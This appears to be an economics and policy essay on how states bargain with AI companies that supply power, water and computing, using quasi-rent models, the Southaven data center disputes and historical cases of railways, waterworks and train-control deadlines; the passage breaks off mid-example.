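# AI companies as suppliers of public infrastructure, and the state's power to bargain with them

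## What AI companies build for the public, and what bargaining power means

Companies that develop large AI models, and the cloud firms that run them, need electricity, water and network links on a scale once limited to utilities and heavy industry. As of late 2026, they build much of this infrastructure themselves, and others have begun to share it. Some also launch satellites, sell computing and AI models to government departments, and pay a large share of the taxes in the places where they locate.

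Governments may later want to regulate these suppliers, sometimes through a costly constraint. This is a rule or commitment that lowers a firm's profit or slows its work, such as required safety equipment, an audit or a delay. It is not obvious whether a firm's role as a supplier makes such a constraint harder or easier to impose. For example, a town that gets its water through a company's pipes will hesitate to fine the company, but the company cannot take the pipes with it if it leaves.

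### Three kinds of supply

The most visible infrastructure that AI companies supply is what they build mainly for their own use and others come to share. Power plants are the largest example. On August 7, 2026, Amazon confirmed that it had acquired GW Ranch, a West Texas site with a permit for 35 gas turbines, as Thomas reported in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (2026). The turbines could generate up to 7.65 gigawatts on paper, but the permit's nominal output of 5 gigawatts is the better guide to what the plant would deliver. The plant will start without a link to the Texas grid, though Amazon says it designed the campus to move to grid service later. In Washington state, Amazon is directly financing construction of a nuclear project of up to 960 megawatts, due in the 2030s, that will supply the regional grid from the start, according to Energy Central's *Amazon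 plans to triple the size of debut X-energy nuclear plant*.

AI companies have also promised to pay for grid upgrades. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers, to pay for every upgrade needed to deliver the power, and to keep paying whether or not they use the electricity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They also promised to coordinate with grid operators so that their backup generators are available in emergencies, and, as MeriTalk reported, to add capacity that "serves the broader public by increasing supply." The pledge is voluntary, as TechInformed points out, and other customers can still end up paying. In early November the utility Entergy backed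 away from its promise that customers would not pay for the power infrastructure of a very large data center project in Louisiana, Harress wrote in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (2026).

The best-known water project is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, launched an $80 million project to build a wastewater recycling plant in October 2025. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in 2026 and made it part of an arm called SpaceXAI.) The plant would clean up to 13 million gallons of municipal wastewater a day for industrial cooling, reducing demand on the aquifer that supplies the region's drinking water. Other industrial users could also use the recycled water, according to the trade report *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*. The company paused the work in 2026 to concentrate on its second Memphis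 data center, Colossus 2. It said at the time that other projects were more immediate and the plans had not changed, in a statement reproduced in E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*.

With services, by contrast, the government or the public is the customer from the first day. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and that the company launched a government version of its chatbot, Grok, the same day. SpaceX launches rockets and runs a satellite internet network, and in June 2026 it raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public. Amazon's chief executive told investors on July 30, 2026 that the company's cloud business was growing at its fastest rate in 18 quarters and that customers wanted more computing than its data centers could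 supply.

The remaining kind is money, which includes taxes, wages and gifts to host towns. The signatories of the March pledge promised to hire and train people from the communities where they build. SpaceXAI's power site at Southaven, Mississippi, has a $7 million sound wall, which is partly a gift to the town and partly a remedy for the site's own noise. By Gaffney's account, it does little to muffle the turbines. Any count of this money should subtract what the public gives up, since a county may gain a large taxpayer while the national treasury loses revenue. The Climate and Community Institute, a progressive think tank that campaigns against the data center boom, calculates that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025 (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026, *AI First*).

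A company can withhold each kind of supply in a different way. Amazon could not shut down an off-grid plant to punish Texas without shutting down its own data center. Once the plant feeds the grid, Amazon could cut its exports and keep its data center running. A seller of cloud computing or AI models can drop one customer and go on serving the rest, losing only that customer's fees. A company usually stops paying taxes and wages only when it closes or shrinks, so threatening to withdraw them means threatening to leave.

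### When a firm can bear a demand

Bargaining power is how costly a demand one side can make the other accept, given what each loses if they fail to agree. Two conditions turn this into something one can reason with. The first is about the firm, which can bear a demand costing *C* if

*C* < *Q*.

*C* is what it costs the firm to obey over some period, say a year: the price of the equipment, the auditor's fee, the sales it loses while it waits. *Q* is the firm's quasi-rent over the same period. Economists use the word for what a firm earns by staying, beyond its avoidable costs and beyond what its movable equipment would earn elsewhere:

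*Q* = *R* − *V* − *M*.

*R* is revenue at the site. *V* is the costs the firm would avoid by leaving, such as fuel, wages, repairs and the cost of anything it has yet to build. *M* is what the chips and other movable machines would earn, net of costs, at the next best site. Money already spent on foundations is not in the formula, because the firm would not get it back by leaving.

*M* stands in for the firm's outside option, which is what the firm gets if the dealing ends. A good outside option makes *Q* small. Marciniak argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that a few very large electricity customers can affect the planning of a whole system and still choose among jurisdictions. These customers have the most choice before construction starts.

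Southaven provides a real demand to compare with *Q*. The turbines there power Colossus 2, just across the state line in Memphis. In November 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulators released details of penalties against SpaceXAI for starting to build its Southaven data center facilities without the permits that state water pollution law requires. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that the company had told investors the penalties might reach $6.1 million. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt site would bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, or $6.1 million about every five hours.

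Revenue is not quasi-rent, and a site that trains models earns its income later and indirectly, so *R* has to stand for what the firm expects to earn. Still, on these numbers the fine would exceed *Q* only if *Q* were less than a tenth of one percent of revenue. The company's conduct also suggests that the fines would not drive it away. At about the time it disclosed the possible fines, Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven. Announcements are easy to make, but this would be an odd one from a firm about to leave.

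An order to stop work until the permits came through would cost far more than a fine. One month without the same 1,000-megawatt site would cost between $800 million and $1 billion in revenue, more than a hundred times the largest fine. Developers already pay more to avoid delay. A private power plant generally costs more than a grid connection, but it lets them avoid a wait that can last as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). When a firm says that a rule is too expensive, it is therefore worth asking whether the rule charges the firm money or delays its work.

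Building raises *Q*. Suppose a water plant costs $80 million to build and $10 million to run over its life, and is worth $100 million to the company. Before construction, the company stands to gain $10 million, so it would cancel the project if faced with a demand costing $15 million. The plant has no other use, so once it is built, the company can't recover the $80 million by leaving. Leaving would now forfeit $90 million, so the company would rather pay the same $15 million.

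How far *Q* rises depends on what the company builds. Marciniak, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), compares data centers with the fiber-optic networks of the 1990s. Fiber is durable and anyone can use it, whereas AI processors lose value quickly and may suit only certain software. Chips are also easy to ship. So a data center full of expensive chips may tie its owner to the site less than its price suggests, and the tie comes mostly from the substations, buildings and pipes. The Southaven turbines are an extreme case, because the company chose portable machines that can be removed quickly and so add little to *Q*. Regulators counted 69 turbines there in July 2026. After the site gained a connection to the public grid, the company was expected to cut the number to 21 and then to 12 by the end of the year, according to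 The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall*.

Plants that exist only as announcements add nothing. Newsroom America, citing Cleanview, puts planned on-site gas capacity at American data centers above 115 gigawatts, of which 15.8 gigawatts were under construction and 4.9 were running. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, tracks 165 gigawatts of proposals in the United States, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that the total does not predict what developers will build. The gap of about 50 gigawatts between the two counts gives some indication of how loose announcements are. Construction does bind a company, and Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reports that capacity under construction roughly quadrupled between June and October 2026.

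### When a state can hold to a demand

The second condition is about the government. A state can hold to a demand worth *B* if

*B* > *p* × *L*.

*B* is the value of the demand to the public, such as cleaner air, a lower risk of accidents, or revenue. *L* is the interruption loss, which is the public's daily loss if the service stops, multiplied by the number of days until a substitute works. *p* is the state's estimate of the chance that the firm stops supplying the service if the state insists on the demand.

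Suppose losing a water service would cost a city $2 million a day and a replacement would take 30 days. Then *L* is $60 million. If officials put the chance that the supplier walks away at one in five, *p* × *L* is $12 million, and they can insist on any demand worth more than that. If another supplier could take over in three days, the threshold would fall to $1.2 million. The state's outside option enters the model through the number of days a replacement takes.

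All the values have to cover the same period, because comparing one year's benefit with the whole of a possible loss makes almost any rule look too risky. Suppose a rule is worth $20 million a year to the public, an interruption would cost $60 million once, and *p* is one half. Over one year, the rule is worth $20 million against an expected loss of $30 million, so the state drops it. Over five years, the rule is worth $100 million, and the state keeps it, provided it still estimates a one-half chance that the firm leaves at any point in those five years. *C* and *Q* must then cover five years too.

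The condition also assumes that the state gets *B* whether the firm stays or leaves. This is true of a rule against pollution, because the firm's local pollution ends in either case, but not of a tax, because the state cannot collect it from a firm that has left. For demands like a tax, the condition becomes (1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which is harder to meet, and much harder when *p* is large.

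| | The state holds to the demand | The state drops the demand |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm can bear it (*C* < *Q*)** | The firm complies and keeps supplying | The firm escapes a rule it could have afforded |
| **The firm cannot bear it (*C* > *Q*)** | The firm stops supplying and the public loses *L* | Supply continues without the rule |

Dependence raises *L*. Herrera writes in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) that a system becomes infrastructure when others organize their practices around it, when taking part requires access to it, and when replacing it causes serious disruption. The first two raise the loss per day, and the third raises the number of days the loss lasts. Marciniak, writing about human rights, similarly argues that a private supplier's power is most dangerous when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its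 decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Importance and difficulty of replacement are the two factors of *L*, and opacity makes *p* hard to estimate.

In the Southaven dispute, officials argued over *L* in public. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued to stop the unpermitted turbines. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, writing that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security," as quoted in Mississippi Free Press' *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit* (2026). In support, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

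That claim of a very large loss is weaker than it sounds. If there are four such models, there are three substitutes, and the loss depends on how many days a switch would take. The same official testified, according to ESG Dive, that xAI uses Colossus 2 to train and upgrade its models. A halt there would first delay new versions, while any version already running on other machines could continue. The turbines were also replaceable, since the grid connection allowed the company to plan on removing most of them within months of the filing.

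Usually *p* is the chance that the firm responds to a demand by walking away. In this case, though, the NAACP demanded that the turbines stop, so complying would itself have caused the interruption. For demands like this, *p* is close to one however large *Q* is, and the only remaining question is whether *B* exceeds *L*.

### Why the state's ignorance of *Q* matters

A firm knows its own quasi-rent fairly well, but the state does not. When the firm warns that a rule will drive it out, the threat is real if *C* exceeds *Q* and a bluff if it does not. The firm loses nothing by giving the same warning in either case, so officials have to guess whether the threat is real, and that guess goes into *p*.

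Suppose a demand costs the firm $100 million and is worth $200 million to the public, and an interruption would cost the public $500 million (*L*). Officials believe that *Q* could be anything from zero to $400 million, each value equally likely. The chance that *Q* is below $100 million (*p*) is then one in four, so *p* × *L* is $125 million and the state keeps its demand. Now the firm's consultants persuade officials that *Q* cannot be more than $200 million. The chance rises to one half, *p* × *L* becomes $250 million, and the state drops the demand. If the true *Q* was $300 million, the firm would have complied, and the public has lost $200 million of benefit to a bluff. Officials can also make the opposite mistake, treating a real threat as a bluff and losing the service.

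Officials learn more about a firm's plans when it has to put money behind its claims. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) records that requests for new power from an Ohio utility fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13 after the utility introduced a special tariff for very large customers. Rules of this kind make applicants put capital at risk through fees, deposits or minimum bills. The tariff sorted projects before construction, which is easier than judging a threat to leave from a firm already on site, but in both cases a state can give more weight to what a firm pays for than to what it merely asserts. Officials can also check what a listed company tells its investors, which may contradict the company if it plays down its prospects to a regulator.

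### What the model leaves out

The two conditions are an illustration, and nobody has measured *Q* or *L* for Southaven. The table does not allow for the two sides settling on part of a demand, as they can in practice. The model also treats "the state" as one actor with one set of losses, but at Southaven the people who hear the turbines live in Mississippi, the data center is in Tennessee, and the customer whose dependence the Justice Department cited is the Pentagon.

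Elections change whose *B* counts. Harress reports that on November 3, 2026, voters across the United States rejected data center projects and initiatives by wide margins. Yau and colleagues credit local opposition with helping to block or stall 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. An official who expects to lose office over a data center may hold to a demand that he would drop based on *p* × *L* alone, and one who has campaigned on jobs may drop a demand that he would otherwise keep.

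Courts can impose a demand that regulators chose not to make. Mississippi's regulators had allowed the Southaven turbines to run, but on October 30 a federal judge ruled that the gas plant's construction had likely violated the state's air regulations and let the NAACP's suit go forward, according to The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed*. *Q* has no bearing on the judge's first question, which was whether the company had broken the rules.

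A firm can lobby to change what officials believe about *p* and *L*, or to change the rule, and it will do so whenever lobbying costs less than *C*. Federal support has the same effect, whoever prompted it. Coleman, in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (2026), calls the Justice Department's June filing an aggressive new strategy for protecting data center power from citizen suits under the Clean Air Act. If the strategy succeeds, local people will no longer be able to press such demands in court and will have to rely on the goodwill of agencies that want the data centers built.

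Reputation matters because both sides will deal again. A supplier that cut off one government would alarm its other customers, and a state that pressed one builder too hard would make the next more cautious. In June 2026 the mayor of Memphis said that SpaceXAI's president had committed to resume work on the wastewater-treatment plant by the first quarter of 2027, and residents asked for that in writing, according to Johnson's *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility* (2026). The company sent a letter in September. City officials have since confirmed that construction will resume in January, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI's wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

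## How sunk investment gives the state power over the builder

Because building raises a company's quasi-rent, a government that had to offer good terms to attract a project can ask for more once the project is built. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon introduced this idea as the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. According to Eden (2000), he applied it to natural resources.

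Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe how bargaining power shifts from a company to the host government. Before investing, the company can choose among several countries or has skills that the host lacks, so the host offers incentives. After it invests, the government can hold its assets hostage. The project may also turn out far more profitable than expected, with the profits going abroad, and local firms may learn enough to take over the work. If officials come to think that the country is getting a bad deal, they demand better terms, through measures ranging from higher taxes to seizure.

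Only the hostage step depends on sunk investment. A mining company risks finding no ore, and the terms that persuaded it to take that risk look too generous once it finds some, even if it could still leave. The state also gains power when local firms learn the trade, because it then has a better alternative to the company. All three effects can occur at the same copper mine, so the nationalizations of the 1970s, which made Vernon's idea famous, do not show how much of the governments' power came from sunk investment.

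### The same demand before and after construction

Suppose a company plans a site that will earn $3.0 billion a year and cost $1.0 billion a year to run. Its capital costs, which cover repayment of its spending on building and equipment plus a normal return to investors, are $1.8 billion a year. Some of the equipment could be moved and would earn $0.8 billion a year elsewhere.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before building | After building |
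|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Running costs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Capital costs the company can still avoid | 1.8 | 0 |
| What the movable equipment would earn elsewhere | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Largest demand the company can bear (*Q*)** | **0.2** | **1.2** |

Before construction, the company will abandon the project if the state's demands cost it more than $0.2 billion a year. After construction, it will accept demands of up to $1.2 billion a year. If the state demands $1.1 billion, the company stays because it keeps $0.9 billion a year by staying and would get only $0.8 billion by leaving, although it will never recover what it spent. This $1.0 billion increase in *Q* is the yearly cost of the assets that cannot be moved.

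The table is based on the assumption that the building is worthless to anyone else, which may be wrong. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) separate an asset's value above salvage from its value above what the second-highest bidder would pay, and only the second is open to hold-up. In their example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. If another publisher would pay, say, $5,000, the first can force the price down by only $500, however little the press would fetch as scrap. Likewise, if another operator would rent the company's building for $0.7 billion a year, *Q* drops from $1.2 billion to $0.5 billion.

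Selling the building lets a company escape only demands aimed at that company. A pollution limit or a property tax applies to whoever occupies the site, so a buyer would pay less for the building and the seller would still bear the cost. Sunk investment therefore gives a state more power to enforce rules about a place than rules about a particular firm's conduct.

### Railways: generous grants, then rate laws

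American railways are a good test of whether sunk investment gives the state power over the builder, because track, bridges and embankments are worth little anywhere else. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress granted railway companies about 130 million acres of public land, and towns along possible routes competed to subsidize them. In return, companies that took federal land had to carry the government's troops and freight at reduced rates from the outset.

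The harder terms followed within a few years. In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws to limit what railways could charge, known as the Granger laws after the Grange, a farmers' association. When Wisconsin set its limits in 1874, the two largest railways in the state announced that they would ignore them. The state supreme court ordered them to obey, and they did. They could not take up the track, and they still earned more by running trains at the lower rates than by stopping service.

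The railway companies could, however, stop building. They blamed the law for the halt in new lines, but a financial panic in 1873 had already stopped construction across the country, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed. The legislature repealed most of the law in 1876. Minnesota had retreated the year before, and Iowa followed in 1878. The sunk track gave these states power over the existing railways, but they also wanted more track, which limited how long they used that power.

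The US Supreme Court meanwhile decided that the states had been entitled to use this power. *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) concerned the fees of a Chicago grain warehouse, and the Court applied the same reasoning to railway cases decided alongside it. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control. Against abuse by legislatures, he wrote, "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts." In the worked example, that rule would let a state take the whole $1.2 billion.

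In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Court struck down Nebraska's railway rates because a company was entitled to a fair return on the value of the property it used for the public. This rule gave investors by law roughly the protection they lose by building. Under it, prices in the example would have to cover the $1.0 billion of running costs and the $1.8 billion of capital costs, so a state could take at most $0.2 billion by cutting prices.

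The protection proved weaker than this arithmetic suggests. The value of a railway depends on the rates it may charge, so judges could not use the value to decide the rates without circular reasoning. In 1944 the Supreme Court gave up the formula in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* and asked whether the overall result left the company financially sound. *From Streetcars to Solar Panels*, a legal history of utility investments that customers stopped paying for, shows how much discretion this leaves the state. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, began a nuclear plant based on a reasonable forecast of demand and sensibly abandoned it when demand slowed. A state law made the shareholders bear the cost, and the Court upheld the law, noting that the loss came to only 0.4 percent of the revenue the utility needed each year.

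An explicit promise protects investors better than an implied one. In 1877 Louisiana authorized New Orleans to give a water company the exclusive right to supply the city for 50 years. Two years later the state abolished such monopolies in its constitution, and the city let a hotel owner lay his own pipes. The company sued and won, because the Supreme Court treated the grant as a contract. The city could still end the monopoly if it compensated the company. The owners of a toll bridge in Boston had earlier lost their case when Massachusetts licensed a second bridge nearby that soon became free, because their charter did not rule out a competitor.

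No regulator sets the prices of an AI data center, so the fair-return rule does not cover its owner. For other kinds of regulation, *From Streetcars to Solar Panels* describes a vaguer test, which weighs the economic impact on the owner and the interference with "investment-backed expectations." A state that imposes a costly pollution or safety rule thus has more legal room to take part of *Q* than Nebraska had when it cut railway rates.

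### Waterworks: what companies do when they expect the squeeze

Railway companies in the 1870s had mostly built before the rate laws came, but American water companies had time to see what might happen to them. *Municipalizing American Waterworks, 1897–1915* (Troesken and Geddes, 2003) estimated what made a city more likely to take over, by 1915, a water company that was private in 1897. It controlled for high water rates, water quality, financial trouble and the extent of the pipe network to compare three explanations: that cities stepped in to serve the public, that regulation drove the takeovers, or that cities and companies could not write a contract both would trust.

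The evidence favored the explanation that companies invested less because they could not trust cities to leave them the value of their pipes once they had laid them. Cities then cited the poor service as a reason to take the companies over.

Cutler and Miller (2005), in *Water, Water, Everywhere*, explain that a city could buy a private water company outright, or set up a municipal competitor and in effect bankrupt it. In extreme cases, it could ask the state legislature to revoke the company's charter. A company facing a credible threat of competition from the city would presumably have sold cheaply, since no one else would have bought its pipes.

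Cutler and Miller doubt that public waterworks spread because of fear that governments would exploit sunk investment. Private companies were more likely than public ones to have expensive filtration plants, which are as much a sunk investment as pipes. Other utilities that needed large investments, such as gas, stayed mostly private. They argue instead that modern waterworks cost more than private firms could afford, and that cities could build them once the municipal bond market had developed.

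The companies' filters are hard to reconcile with Troesken and Geddes's theory, though they may not refute it. One conjecture is that filters protected companies from takeover by giving cities less of a pretext, and that the companies cut spending on extending their networks instead. The studies also address somewhat different questions. Troesken and Geddes compare individual companies, with controls, and are the better guide to which ones cities took over. Cutler and Miller use trends and case histories to explain why public ownership grew when it did. Cheap bonds may also have made the squeeze on companies worse, because a city that can afford its own waterworks can make a more believable threat.

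### What the power costs the state

Governments that exploit sunk investment get worse terms on later projects. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackmon and Zeckhauser 1992) models this in the electricity industry as a game in which a firm decides whether to build a plant and a regulator then sets its prices. Once the plant exists, the regulator can allow a price that covers only fuel, wages and supplies, and the firm will keep running it. The low price benefits consumers more than it costs the firm, because they buy electricity they would not have bought at the higher price, so even a regulator who cares equally about both sides is tempted to set it. The firm foresees this and does not build, which leaves consumers worse off than if the regulator could have committed to repaying the investment.

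American regulators partly gave in to the temptation in the 1970s and 1980s. They ruled some of utilities' nuclear spending imprudent and kept it out of customers' bills. Blackmon and Zeckhauser cite a 1987 official estimate that the excluded spending would eventually total about $5 billion to $6 billion, or some 6 percent of utilities' investment in nuclear plants since 1974. Regulators also held down the profits they allowed on everything else. The real return on new utility investment averaged less than 2 percent a year from 1974 to 1987.

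Many wary investors still invest but charge more. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, a World Bank study of more than 1,000 contracts in Latin America and the Caribbean, explains that investors who fear expropriation demand a premium, which raises the price of the service. The World Bank estimates that premium at 2 to 6 percentage points on the cost of capital. If the invented site above cost $10 billion to build and equip, 2 points would come to $0.2 billion a year. That is all the surplus the company expected, and the project would not go ahead. At 6 points the premium would be $0.6 billion a year, and the state would have to give up $0.4 billion a year to make the company indifferent again.

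Politicians can raise the premium without passing a law. Oxera's *Risky business*, a consultancy's case study of Britain's energy transmission company National Grid, suggests that talk of nationalization or intervention can lower a utility's value, partly by raising its cost of capital. Spain went further in 2014 and changed the terms for renewable energy by decree. It installed no wind power in 2015, according to IJGlobal, a trade publication on infrastructure finance. But Spain had already stopped offering support to new plants in 2012, so lost trust explains only part of the lack of new wind power.

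Many governments sign bilateral investment treaties, which let foreign investors take disputes to international arbitration. *Contracting with Whom?* (Bauerle Danzman 2016) used data on 114 developing countries from 1985 to 2011 and found that the treaties were associated with more investment in infrastructure but not with more foreign investment overall. Investors seem to value a government's binding promise most where they have the most to lose after building. The treaties may not be the cause, though, because governments that sign them may also be courting infrastructure investors in other ways.

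Utilities kept building despite all this, and Blackmon and Zeckhauser think the main reason is that regulators needed the next plant too. This implies that a state will use its power most freely when it wants nothing more from the builder. That fits the nuclear cases, where regulators turned against plants that customers no longer needed. It also suggests that the November 2026 votes against data centers may expose existing ones to harsher treatment as well as block new ones. Officials in a county that doesn't want a second data center lose little by alarming the investors who would have built it, so they have less reason to go easy on the owner of the first.

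### Where the bargain does not obsolesce

Vernon's claim holds up well for mines and oil fields and poorly for factories. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power helped explain the outcomes, but it did not shift to the host country over time as it did in extractive industries. Vachani (1995) examined how foreign companies in India fared between 1973 and 1985, when the government was forcing them to give up ownership. Over several rounds of negotiation, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments kept better terms. A simple hostage theory would predict worse terms for companies with larger investments.

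In the car industry, power sometimes moved toward the company. Eden and colleagues describe a study of Mexico by Bennett and Sharpe (1979), where the government was strongest when carmakers entered, because they wanted access to its market. The companies later built ties with local suppliers and dealers, who stood to lose if the companies left. The book *Capital beyond Borders* finds that host states in the industrialized world also lost bargaining power over carmakers between 1960 and 1994, and attributes this to the growing mobility of production.

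Even owners of immovable assets can defend themselves. The American company Kennecott built alliances inside and outside Chile before the country nationalized its copper mines in 1971, and it received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received none. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy program by moving their rigs out, canceling new investments and enlisting the US government. The Justice Department's support for xAI in the Southaven case is a domestic version of that last tactic.

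These studies share two weaknesses, both of which would make the obsolescing bargain look rarer than it is. Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of a subsidiary that the parent company owned, but a government can raise taxes or tighten rules without changing ownership. Studies of existing subsidiaries also miss the factories that companies never built because they expected worse terms later. Still, the difference between mines and factories appears in the same research, and it has a plausible cause. Eden and colleagues note that manufacturing investments tend to be smaller and more mobile, and that a manufacturer can keep its host interested with a stream of new investment and technology.

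### How much of a data center is sunk

An AI data center is tied to its site, as a mine is, and needs new machines, as a factory does. In April 2025 the consultancy McKinsey projected how the world's spending on AI data centers would be split up to 2030, and the breakdown gives a rough idea of how much an owner could remove from the site.

| Part of the data center | Share of spending | If the owner leaves |
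|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | 60% | Can ship or sell it, but it loses value quickly |
| Power, cooling and electrical equipment | 25% | Can resell some turbines and transformers; grid lines stay |
| Land, buildings and site work | 15% | Stays; land keeps some resale value |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave similar proportions in August 2025. He estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia for chips and related equipment.

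The share of spending that goes into immovable assets overstates how tied a builder is to a site, because buildings last longer than chips. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion. Of that, $30 billion buys computing hardware that lasts five years, and $20 billion buys everything else, which lasts twenty. At a 10 percent return, the hardware costs about $7.9 billion a year and the rest about $2.35 billion. The immovable part is at most 40 percent of the money spent but only 23 percent of the yearly capital cost.

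At the upper end of Cleanview's estimate, such a site brings in $12 billion a year in revenue. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year to run. Before construction, the owner could bear a demand from the state of about $0.75 billion a year. After construction, the owner could bear $3.1 billion if the hardware would earn $7.9 billion a year elsewhere, or about $2.4 billion if the owner could also resell half of the power, cooling and electrical equipment at cost. So even a site full of movable chips gives the state considerable power. At the lower end of Cleanview's range, $10 billion a year, nobody would build the site, but an owner who had built it by mistake would pay up to $1.1 billion a year rather than leave.

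The weakest of these assumptions is that the chips would earn as much elsewhere. They need a building with electricity, and in 2026 developers may wait years for a grid connection. If the chips stood idle for three months during a move, they would lose about $2 billion of their yearly value. If they had nowhere to go for a whole year, the owner would give up nearly $11 billion by leaving, and *Q* for that year would be more than three times as large. When electricity is scarce, the valuable asset is the site, including its permit and grid connection, which the owner cannot move. The shortage also strengthens a state's bargaining position before construction, if the state has electricity to offer.

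A government can also use a contract to make a company's costs sunk. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, for example, envisages companies paying for power infrastructure even after they leave, so leaving would no longer avoid that cost. If $0.4 billion of the $1 billion in running costs became a fixed charge of this kind, *Q* would rise from $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion. To be sure of this effect, a state would have to write the charge into a tariff or a contract.

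The sunk money often belongs to someone other than the AI developer. A developer that rents computing from a cloud company has no buildings for the state to use as leverage, and its lease determines how soon it can leave. State pressure on the site then falls on the cloud company, which can comply with a noise limit but has little control over how the developer tests its models.

An owner also gets a chance to leave each time its chips wear out, after about five years, when it must decide whether to buy new hardware for the old site or for a new one. A new site would cost it another $2.35 billion a year for power, cooling and buildings, so it will renew the old site unless meeting the state's demands would cost over $2.35 billion a year more than meeting the new location's. If the owner already has an empty building with power elsewhere, it will leave over a much smaller difference.

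## How dependence on a service gives the supplier power over the state

A railway company cannot take its track away, so leaving would be costly. The state would also be harmed if the trains stopped, because towns depend on them for coal and food. Which side would lose more depends largely on how long the state would need to find a substitute.

### How long an interruption lasts

Suppose a country would lose $50 million a day without a certain service. The government wants a safety rule worth $1 billion to the public, but officials think there is a one-in-five chance that the supplier will stop the service rather than comply. They keep the rule only if it is worth more than the expected loss from a shutdown.

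| Billions of dollars | Substitute takes 200 days | Substitute takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption loss (*L*) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Value of the rule (*B*) | 1 | 1 |
| **The government's decision** | **Withdraws the rule** | **Holds firm** |

The supplier is the same in both columns and equally likely to stop. With these figures, the decision changes when the wait reaches 100 days. A standby arrangement that cut the wait from 200 days to 10 would be worth up to $0.9 billion to the government for this one rule alone. The US government's disputes with SpaceX and Anthropic also depend heavily on how quickly it could switch suppliers.

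### A safety deadline for American railroads

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The commuter train's engineer had been texting. Five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required railroads to install positive train control by December 31, 2015. The system uses computers, radios and trackside devices to track each train and brake it automatically if the crew misses a red signal, goes too fast, or heads into a work zone or through a wrongly set switch. Federal accident investigators had recommended such technology since 1969.

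In 2007, the House voted for a positive train control deadline at the end of 2014 and would have let the transportation secretary grant two-year extensions, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015). A Senate bill had a narrower requirement and a deadline at the end of 2018. After the Chatsworth collision, Congress hurriedly chose the end of 2015 and dropped the power to extend, so only a new law could move the date.

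The requirement applied to main lines that carry passengers or chemicals that are poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine and ammonia. It covered 40 railroads and more than 68,000 miles of track, according to *Positive Train Control* (2015), a Government Accountability Office audit. The large freight railroads expected to spend over $9 billion and equip 23,000 locomotives. Commuter railroads expected to spend another $3.5 billion.

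Senator John Thune said in a speech, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Thune*, that the industry had spent more than $5.5 billion of private money by September 2015. Yet the freight railroads' trade association expected its members to fully equip only 39 percent of their locomotives by the deadline. In late July, BNSF had finished 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives, while Union Pacific had finished none of its 6,532 and Norfolk Southern none of its 3,400.

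The companies then warned that they would stop service. BNSF raised the possibility of running no trains on the lines that needed the system, according to the Surface Transportation Board (2015), which oversees railroads' business practices. Squires (2015), Norfolk Southern's chief executive, wrote to Thune on September 9 that the company might refuse toxic chemicals and passenger trains from January 1. In *Union Pacific Update on Positive Train Control*, Butler (2015) told customers that the railroad would stop taking toxic chemicals on November 30 and suspend passenger trains by the end of December.

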